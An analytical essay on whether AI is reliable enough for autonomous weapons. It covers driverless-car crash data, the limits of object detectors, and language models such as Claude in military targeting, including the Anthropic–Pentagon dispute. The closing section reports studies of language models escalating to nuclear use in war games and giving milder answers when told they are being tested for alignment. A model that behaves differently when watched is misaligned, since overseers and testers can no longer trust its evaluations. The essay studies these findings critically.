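Armies publish little about how their AI fails. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who now runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, has looked for lessons in driverless cars instead. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, she sorts California crashes from 2023 into four groups. Half involved possible false detections, in which a car apparently braked for an obstacle that wasn't there and the driver behind ran into it. Another 33 per cent followed unexpected actions by other people, 10 per cent came from missed detections and 7 per cent from bad planning. Developers had anticipated only missed detections and bad planning, which together caused 17 per cent of the crashes. They discovered the more common problems after the cars were on real roads.

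The figure for false detections is uncertain because a car can also be rear-ended after braking for a good reason. Cummings notes that about 30 per cent of crashes with human drivers are rear-end collisions, so some of the 50 per cent would be expected anyway. The shares also don't measure how often the cars crashed. But the argument for physical testing still holds, because a simulation can only include the dangers that its designers thought of or found in their data.

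One crash shows how a failure can arise between steps. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car detected her and braked hard but still struck her. It then failed to detect that she was underneath and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally sensible after a collision, but here it was dangerous because the software no longer had an accurate picture of what the car had hit.

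More recent data are much more favourable to the machines. Waymo (2026), the largest American robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver by the end of March 2026. It also reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. These are the company's own figures, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Still, such a large difference over so many miles is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on those roads.

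Data from a single city may cover too few miles to compare rates of serious crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.2 over that distance, but they would still have none about 30 per cent of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, zero crashes is consistent with a true rate up to two and a half times the human one. Waymo's stronger evidence in Atlanta comes from less serious crashes, which are common enough to compare.

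*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the zero-failure formula to calculate that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars would have needed about 12.5 years of driving day and night to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet now drives 4 million miles a week and could cover it in about 16 months. Waymo reached this scale by putting its cars into service, where crash reports and police citations revealed many of their errors. An army could gather evidence this way only by using the weapon in war, where there may be no survivors to report its mistakes.

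Waymo's 220 million miles also did not prevent new faults. Its cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), an investigation notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. That September, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The software already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA, explains that the new predictions sometimes made the software classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. All 3,067 vehicles had the fault. Neither the feature nor the new prediction method was obviously dangerous, and the first 100 million miles were evidence only about earlier versions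 of the software.

Waymo knew of no collisions from the fault and had updated every car by November 17. But on January 12, 2026, one of its cars in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. The car had correctly stopped and sent the right question, but the worker's answer, which was meant as a check, caused it to pass the bus.

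The regulator is still examining whether the November update worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a later fault in which cars might detect a flooded lane on a fast road and slow down without stopping, so correct detection did not lead to a correct decision. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

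The comparison with self-driving cars can also favor autonomous weapons. Waymo's record shows that a machine can make strange mistakes and still do much less harm than people. An autonomous weapon might likewise hit fewer civilians than tired drone crews do, and nobody can rule that out without a reliable error rate for those crews. Waymo's crash figures are very good, but they measure cars and people working together, because remote staff help the cars. Cummings goes too far in arguing that this makes claims of AI outdriving people false.

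Driverless cars also have advantages that weapons lack. They drive on mapped roads, no enemy is trying to fool them, and a car that can't interpret its surroundings can usually stop. When Waymo found that its cars might drive into freeway construction zones, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix, according to NHTSA. An army can also restrict a weapon to easier places, but the enemy may be elsewhere.

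### When failure is cheap

A drone can be useful even if it is far less reliable than a car. If a $300 drone destroys its target one time in five, an army spends an average of $1,500 on drones for each target destroyed. At one time in twenty it spends $6,000, which is still very little for destroying a tank. The crew's time and the risk to them may matter more than the price of the drones, but the low price is still a strong argument against demanding 99 per cent mission reliability from every weapon. For expendable drones, a high rate of missions that achieve nothing may be acceptable.

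The argument holds if those failures are harmless, which depends on where the drone can come down as well as on what its software attacks. A drone that loses its target and crashes in an empty field wastes $300, but the Zaporizhzhia drone failed among apartment buildings with a live warhead. Failures are harmless only if there are no civilians or friendly troops anywhere the drone might plausibly crash or attack, or if its warhead can be dependably made safe when something goes wrong.

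The drone also has to stop when it can't complete its attack. If it loses the tank it was tracking and starts looking for something similar, that can lead to an unintended engagement. Directive 3000.09 requires that a weapon end the attack or get further input from an operator if it can't complete the attack within its set time, area and other limits. Without a radio link, the drone can't get that input, so it has to end the attack, and its software has to recognise that it has reached a limit.

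Low reliability also means more launches, and each launch could harm civilians. Suppose one launch in 200 does. Destroying 100 targets with drones that succeed one time in five takes about 500 launches and causes two or three such incidents. Drones that succeed four times in five, with the same rate of harm per launch, need about 125 launches and probably cause one incident or none. Cheap drones make 500 launches affordable for the army, but they do not reduce the harm to civilians.

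## Recognising an object and identifying a lawful target

A weapon that picks its own targets from images usually locates them with an object detector, such as the YOLOv5 network that investigators reported finding in the Russian V2U. Detectors have become good at recognising objects in images similar to those they were trained on. But an image often doesn't contain enough information to determine whether an army may lawfully attack an object.

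### From an image to a confidence score

To build a detector, engineers collect thousands of images in which people have drawn a box round each object and labelled it. A neural network predicts the boxes and labels, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the human answers. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of how detectors perform in unfamiliar conditions, the finished network produces a box, a class label such as "truck", and a confidence score for each object in a new image.

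YOLO ("You Only Look Once") networks process the whole image in one pass, which makes them fast enough for live video. Developers choose a threshold and discard every box that scores below it. If a frame yields "truck, 0.91" and "tank, 0.34", a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the truck, while 0.3 keeps both. The threshold therefore controls the trade-off between missed targets and false alarms.

A score of 0.91 can be trusted as a probability only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that detections with scores near 0.9 are right about 90 per cent of the time. Many detectors are not calibrated. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of infrared person detection, cites an influential earlier finding that deep networks are systematically overconfident. Engineers can correct for this by rescaling the scores against labelled test images, but Deshmukh and colleagues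 warn that calibration often fails when conditions change. Rescaling also does not improve the detector itself. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the scores, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

Even a perfectly calibrated score gives only the probability that an object has been correctly recognised, not the probability that a strike on it is lawful. If such a detector gives "tank, 0.9", about nine in ten boxes with that score contain a tank. The score does not indicate whose tank it is, whether the crew is trying to surrender, or how many people live in the house behind it. The people who labelled the training images marked tanks, not lawful targets, so the network could not learn from them which tanks may lawfully be attacked.

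Designers can easily confuse recognising an object with identifying a lawful target. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) describes an experimental system of remotely operated vehicles whose software labelled anyone holding a gun a "probable terrorist". It displayed the network's score as the percentage probability that the person was a terrorist, when the score was at best the probability that the person had a gun. The software would have given the same label to a soldier on the operator's own side, and the paper mentions telling armed servicemen from armed strangers only as a possible improvement.

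### Type, side and legal status

Recognising a type of vehicle is the easiest of the identification tasks, because a vehicle's shape is visible. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested models that match images to written descriptions, using pictures of 18 kinds of military vehicle, including several similar tanks. Without special training on those vehicles, the best model classified 88.5 per cent correctly in clear images, compared with less than 6 per cent for random guessing.

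Telling friend from enemy is harder than recognising an object. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, so software that recognised every T-72 still could not distinguish one side's tanks from the other's. Soldiers rely on painted markings, radio signals, the direction a vehicle is facing and reports of where their own units are. Mud can cover a marking, and the enemy can copy it. Reports of friendly positions are more useful, but they go out of date, and a drone without a radio link cannot receive new ones after launch. If friendly troops advance into its search area while it is in the air, its software will still be using their old positions.

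Type can also fail to settle whether a vehicle is military at all. Fighters and farmers may drive the same pickup truck.

Judging whether a person may be attacked is even harder, because the answer can change within a minute while the person's appearance stays much the same. Under the First Additional Protocol, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Fighters gain protection when they clearly show that they want to surrender, or when wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Lawyers call these fighters *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight".

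*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that medics may wear an emblem, but most protected people have to be recognised from their condition or behaviour, and a fully autonomous weapon would have to do this by itself. From above, a wounded man lying still can look like a sniper. Even checking whether someone is armed is difficult. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that no public model was robust enough for general weapon detection, so the framework's developers trained their own. They included pictures of phones, wallets, banknotes and cards to train the network not to classify these as weapons.

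*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) gives a more hopeful assessment. It argues that recognising protected symbols, basic signs of surrender and perhaps people who are *hors de combat* ranges from easy to difficult, "but not impossible". Its demonstration used a standard detector to find the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. This is one of the easier tasks, because a red cross has a fixed shape and is meant to be seen.

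Such software would still be worth having, because a weapon that held its fire whenever it detected a red cross, a white flag or raised hands would spare some people it would otherwise kill, even if it missed many others. But the absence of a white flag is weak evidence that a person is still fighting, so the software would be a poor basis for permission to attack.

### One sight, several meanings

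Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, describes two ambiguous scenes in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A figure in a second-floor window could be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. A detector could label "child" and "person" correctly every time without helping a soldier choose between these explanations. The soldier would want to know what the child did a minute earlier, whether the neighbours had fled, and whether anyone had fired from that building before.

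Ramos also describes a mistake of his own. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-powered scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. The platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

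Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them, and that AI "structurally cannot replace" people in close ground combat. The 2009 incident only weakly supports that conclusion, because experienced soldiers made the mistake with good equipment and several sources that agreed. Ramos acknowledges that software that combined the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The incident is better evidence that identification needs more than a sharp image, because the snipers already had excellent optics, and a reliable record of where every Ranger was might have helped them more than a better scope.

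The agreement between the sources may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because once the intercepts had led everyone to expect the enemy, the snipers and the machine-gunners were likely to interpret any movement as the enemy's. An automated system that combined several sensors could make the same error if one early label influenced how it interpreted everything else.

### When targets are rare

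False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms when there are few real targets. Suppose a drone searches an area containing 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military and 980 are civilian. Its detector flags 95 per cent of the military vehicles and 2 per cent of the civilian ones. It will flag 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones.

Slightly more than half of its alarms are therefore false. A weapon that attacked everything the detector flagged would hit about as many civilian vehicles as military ones, even though the detector classifies about 98 per cent of all vehicles correctly. If a share *r* of the vehicles is military, the chance that an alarm is right is 0.95*r* / (0.95*r* + 0.02(1 − *r*)). The table applies this formula to the same detector in different places.

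| Military vehicles among 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 9% |

A manufacturer that tested a detector on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles could truthfully report that 98 per cent of its alarms were correct. If an army used the same detector on a busy road behind the front, where most vehicles are civilian, a much smaller share of alarms would be correct, even with the same software and weather. Scores calibrated on the balanced test would be far too high there.

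To make 95 per cent of alarms correct when only 20 vehicles in 1,000 are military, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. By the 3/*n* rule, they would have to test the detector on about 3,000 varied civilian vehicles without a single false alarm to demonstrate a rate that low. Changing where the drone looks is often easier. If scouts report a column of 20 vehicles and 15 of them are military, the original detector will find about 14 of the 15 and will probably flag none of the other five. In that case the scouts have done most of the identification. A person checking each alarm can also remove some of the false ones, if the picture is good enough.

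### Outside the training conditions

The 95 and 2 per cent in this example are fixed, but real error rates change with the conditions. Deshmukh and colleagues distinguish several kinds of distribution shift. Light, weather or a different camera can change how everything looks. The mix of objects can change, as it does between the rows of the table. The surroundings can also change, as when a network trained on vehicles in fields is used to recognise vehicles beside factories.

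An object's surroundings affect how a network classifies it because training reinforces any pattern that separates the classes, whether or not the pattern belongs to the object. If every tank in the training images stands on grass and every truck on tarmac, a network can score well by recognising grass.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested for this in radar images. On the standard benchmark, MSTAR, which contains ten kinds of military vehicle, a modern network classified 99.1 per cent of images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle, and trained and tested the network on what was left. It still classified 73.3 per cent correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On a newer benchmark of 40 civilian vehicle types, it scored 63.3 per cent with the vehicles removed, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing.

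Shaya also trained the network on images from two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it in a city, a factory and woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8 per cent in the familiar settings to 22.8 per cent in the new ones. Training and testing on the vehicle alone raised accuracy in the new settings to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors. But most of the drop remained, which suggests that vehicles also look different on radar when trees or buildings surround them.

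A new viewing angle similarly reduced accuracy. When the radar's downward angle differed by 15 degrees from that of the nearest training images, average accuracy was 57 per cent, and at 45 degrees it was 26 per cent. Results were even worse for vehicle types that had no training images from the tested angle when most other types did. The network usually labelled them as one of the types it had been trained on from that angle. If an army has photographed the enemy's vehicles thoroughly and local civilian ones poorly, the network could therefore label civilian vehicles as military.

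The newer benchmark's paper, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), compared many networks and found the same general pattern. The best accuracy was 96.4 per cent in familiar conditions and 33.6 per cent when scenes changed from simple to cluttered. Some changes did little harm, and the best network still reached 89.2 per cent when trained on one radar frequency band and tested on another. Both papers required networks to tell apart 40 civilian vehicle models, some of them very similar cars, which is harder than telling a tank from a bus. The exact percentages therefore should not be applied to a weapon that needs to recognise only broad classes.

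How well a detector finds objects in thermal images can depend heavily on where the objects are. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, compared detectors trained to find small drones. It used mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. One detector scored 0.999 over water and 0.986 against the sky, but only 0.617 in urban areas and 0.573 in front of buildings. At the confidence threshold the researchers used, it missed 12 per cent of the drones over water and 68 per cent in urban areas.

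The same detector scored 0.747 on its own test images but only 0.010 on images from another collection. The second collection was unusually hard. It used false colours where the first used shades of grey, and even a detector trained on it scored only 0.418. The original detector scored 0.732 on a third collection, so moving to new images sometimes barely lowers the score. Developers cannot safely assume either result before they test.

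Most of the errors in Lenhard's urban scenes were missed drones, and only about 2 per cent of the detections there were false. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also describes changed conditions as harming detectors mainly through misses. For an attacking weapon, missing a target is usually less harmful than striking the wrong one. But misses are not always the main problem. In one of the transfers between collections that Lenhard and colleagues tested, 76 per cent of detections were false.

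Detection software downloaded from the internet does poorly on military footage. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), a project of European research institutes and arms companies, tested eight families of detector on 3,316 video frames from France and Norway. The detectors had to find people and vehicles, but did not have to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The best average precision was 29.3 out of 100. On small objects seen from the air, no detector reached 10 on a stricter version of the score. Some errors, such as a box that left out a tank's gun barrel, would hardly matter in practice. A company with plenty of its own battlefield video would probably do much better, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on such data is still crucial.

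Training helps, but not equally in all conditions. When van Woerden and colleagues trained the final layer of one model on their military vehicles, its accuracy in clear images rose from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent. But as simulated snow covered more of the image, the model kept an average of only 36 per cent of its clear-image accuracy, compared with 54 per cent before training. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of roughly 30 per cent both before and after training.

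Large drops in accuracy are common but not inevitable. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues generated training images to adapt aerial vehicle detectors to new places, and improved their scores by 4 to 23 per cent over training on the original places alone. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of landmine detectors, every detector lost accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, but the best fell only from 0.880 to 0.799. Larger or newer models also did better in several of these studies, so these limits will probably ease, at least for drones that can carry the computers to run them.

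An enemy will try to make the weapon misidentify targets. Armies have long used dummy tanks and mock airbases to deceive aerial observers, as *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) notes. A drone that destroys a dummy only wastes its warhead. Deception is more dangerous to civilians when fighters disguise themselves or their vehicles as civilian, because the attacker may respond by accepting weaker evidence that a target is military.

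Camouflage can make objects harder to recognise for automated detectors as well as for people. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, found that a detector trained only on uncamouflaged military vehicles scored about a third lower on camouflaged ones. Adding AI-edited training images recovered a little under half of the loss, but the defender can then change the camouflage again.

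### Human error and machine patience

People misidentify targets too, as Ramos's platoon did. Heller (2023), a scholar of international law, argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. That is a fair criticism of anyone who would reject a weapon for a single error. In a reply, Bo challenges the whole "Humans vs. AWS" comparison and the claim that autonomous weapons will achieve unprecedented accuracy.

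The recognition studies above mainly compare detectors with one another, so they can't settle whether software or soldiers identify targets better. Software may well be better than a tired conscript at naming vehicles in clear images, and if so, an army would have good reason to use it. That result would not carry over to recognising surrender, for which there are no comparable figures for either software or soldiers. An army can also use the two together, since software can warn a soldier who is about to make a mistake.

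The argument from patience is more specific. A soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may have to shoot or risk being killed. A drone has no life to protect, so it can wait to see what the man takes out. This advantage could be very large in the 1,000-vehicle example. If the detector had to flag a vehicle on two independent looks, false alarms would fall from about 20 to fewer than one, and the detector would still find 18 of the 20 military vehicles.

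A detector's second look at an object is rarely independent of its first, however. A lorry that resembles a rocket launcher will still resemble one a second later. Flying round to the other side provides new evidence, but the detector may be less accurate from there if its training images did not cover that side. *ATRNet-STAR* tested networks trained on radar images of vehicles seen from within one 60-degree arc, and the best identified only 29 per cent correctly from other directions. When the possible target is a person, waiting helps only if the software can interpret what it observes. Ten minutes of watching might show a soldier that the crouching child is playing, but a detector that labels each frame separately would only repeat the label "child".

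A small drone also can't wait for long before its battery runs down, and a commander whose troops are under fire may not want it to. The advantage of being able to wait comes from keeping people away from the danger, and the pilot of a remotely operated drone has it too, so it is a good argument for uncrewed weapons but gives little reason to remove the pilot.

### Where recognition is good enough

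Recognition is good enough for autonomous attack when the target has a distinctive signature, few harmless things resemble it, and testing has covered the conditions in which the weapon will operate. Air-defence radars and missiles closing on a warship meet this standard. Drones seen against open sky or water can meet it if the users have ruled out friendly and civilian aircraft. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, which fits Lenhard's results for sky and water.

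Tanks and rocket launchers on open ground are a borderline case. Current detectors can probably recognise them well enough if commanders know that civilians and friendly troops have left the area, and if the software has passed tests in similar terrain, weather and season. Commanders can't tell from the detector's score whether civilians and friendly troops have left.

Object recognition is not good enough to pick out military cars, pickups and lorries in civilian traffic, or to tell apart two armies fighting at close quarters with the same types of tank. It is also not good enough to choose people as targets wherever civilians, wounded soldiers or soldiers trying to surrender may be present. This includes front lines that every civilian has left, because soldiers there still get wounded and surrender.

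## Language models in planning and targeting

An object detector can label a vehicle in an image. A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, can read that label alongside an intercepted phone call, a patrol report and a commander's orders, and write an assessment of what the vehicle is doing. Developers train these models on huge collections of text, and the same model can summarise a report, write code or draft a battle plan. The most capable ones, known as frontier models, run on data-centre computers too large for a small drone. Armies therefore use them mostly at headquarters, where staff look for targets, decide which to strike and assess the results.

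### From summaries to agents

Summarising intelligence is the simplest of these uses. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American programmes that go further. One of them, Thunderforge, uses language models to draft operations plans and orders and to test courses of action in automated wargames.

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent works towards a given goal in a loop. The language model chooses a step, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses the next step. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) describes a commander who thinks a hostage is on one of several trucks and asks which one. An agent could search every camera feed for the colour of the hostage's clothes, send a drone for a closer look if the evidence was weak, and name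 the most likely truck. Older software could do this only if its programmers had anticipated the request.

Davidovic wrote in April 2026 that it was unclear how far such projects had progressed. That June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence feeds and offer commanders targeting options "within seconds". Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes the Pentagon as saying that the agents do not select targets autonomously.

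### Maven and Claude

The best-documented use of a language model in war is inside the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main orchestration software. Maven began in 2017 as a project to search drone video for militants' hideouts. The software company Palantir has since developed it into a system that combines many sources of data and recommends actions. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the language model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, and that commanders can now ask for lists of a certain kind of target, such as radar stations.

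American forces used the combined system in the 2026 war against Iran. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, the system suggested targets, gave their coordinates, ranked them by importance and evaluated strikes afterwards. US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by April 9, according to Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity.

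These figures count strikes, so they don't show how many of the targets Maven found. Armed forces also prepare target lists long before a war starts. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that commentators have exaggerated Claude's part, because Claude is only one component of Maven, the more important system. The public evidence comes largely from unnamed officials and doesn't include how often staff rejected Maven's suggestions or how often the suggestions were wrong. It is therefore good evidence that the software is fast, but we can learn very little from it about the software's accuracy.

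Anthropic's contract terms allowed most of this work. They permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The ban apparently still allowed Claude to propose targets for people to approve. Anthropic could not enforce the ban by technical means, because it can't see what the military asks Claude to do.

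### Anthropic's argument

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of February 27, 2026. The day before the deadline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly explained the company's refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The title uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense. His argument about weapons has four premises.

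Amodei first concedes that partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine are vital to the defence of democracies, and that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic's objection is therefore to using fully autonomous weapons now, and Amodei could drop it later without contradicting himself.

The next premise is that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei based this on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. That knowledge is relevant, but the public statement gives no error rate and describes no test.

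Amodei adds that without proper oversight such weapons cannot be relied on to show the critical judgment of professional troops, and that they need guardrails "which don't exist today". The statement does not describe the guardrails.

The last premise is that Anthropic "will not knowingly provide a product" that endangers American troops and civilians. Amodei concludes that the contract should exclude fully autonomous weapons for now. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

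The argument concerns frontier models, so it does not directly apply to the Phalanx, the Harpy or the small detection network in a V2U. Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely", whereas the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that a person supervises. It is unclear whether Anthropic's ban would cover a weapon that Claude directed under an officer's supervision.

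Reliability and guardrails are also separate requirements. Even if next year's model almost never misidentified a target, Amodei could still object that nobody had built a dependable way to limit or stop it.

### The Pentagon's answer and the courts

Hegseth replied that the department must have access to Anthropic's models "for every LAWFUL purpose". At a meeting on February 24, he had called the company's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He was addressing who gets to decide, without disputing that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

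There is a good case for leaving that decision to the government, because voters can remove a government that fights badly but not a company's chief executive. A contract term can also cause trouble during an operation. According to a court declaration by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to its limits. If that is accurate, the arrangement would work badly during a missile attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues more generally that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

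A tool can be unfit for a lawful purpose. An army may lawfully destroy an enemy tank, but Claude may still be a poor choice for finding it. If the government alone decides which uses to allow, it must also establish through its own tests that the model is good enough. A supplier that knows of a weakness in its model has an ordinary reason to refuse a sale, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. The immediate stakes in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic were also smaller than they appeared. Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, reports that the Pentagon had publicly denied that it intended to remove people from targeting decisions.

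After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars it from supplying sensitive military systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts under different laws.

The California district court ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The court also found that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model after the military has deployed it. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department under the other law. The majority concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit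 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority also held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continuing to use Claude in its systems was a national-security risk.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On November 20, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

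Anthropic appears to have kept both of its restrictions, although the two sides came close to a deal. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Anthropic has continued to work with the government on cybersecurity.

Other companies have loosened their limits. Drinkall notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta had all removed bans on military use from their policies by 2025. By late February 2026, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to contracts for all lawful purposes, according to Nolan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless told staff that the company would seek the same two limits as Anthropic in negotiations over classified work. OpenAI then announced a new Pentagon deal that reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". A company that accepts "all lawful uses"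 may therefore still be able to set some technical limits, but it is unclear what these would prevent.

### Guessing and simulated wars

Amodei's claim about reliability rests partly on weaknesses that the California district court recorded as undisputed. Language models, including Claude, can repeat mistaken judgments from their training data, and the court added that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision.

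Models can also guess instead of answering "I don't know." Suppose two models each answer 70 questions out of 100 correctly. On the other 30, the first guesses wrongly 20 times and answers "I don't know" 10 times, while the second guesses wrongly once and answers "I don't know" 29 times. An intelligence officer would much prefer the second model, even though both are equally accurate on the 100 questions.

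A model in Maven can consult files, so it should make fewer factual errors than it would from memory. But the files often lack important targeting information, such as whether a family has moved back into a house. A model that fills such gaps with plausible guesses could get people killed.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 war games. On each turn, both players secretly chose from a list of actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of its games, and none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. But two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war resulted from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one.

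GPT-5.2's behaviour varied the most between games. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. The study also had no human players for comparison, and no army proposes to let a language model launch nuclear weapons. The results are still a warning for planners, because a model that seems cautious in one exercise may give very different advice in another.

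*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) is more directly useful to testers. In its experiment, 20 recent models rated willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios, which varied in the chance of success, public support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. When Chupilkin repeated the experiment with one extra sentence in the prompt, "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop for every model.

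The models' apparent priorities also changed. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight they gave to civilian casualties.

The extra sentence was unusually blunt, and the result does not prove that the models were deceiving anyone. But if a model behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested, even 3,000 weapons trials without a failure may reveal little about how it will behave in war.

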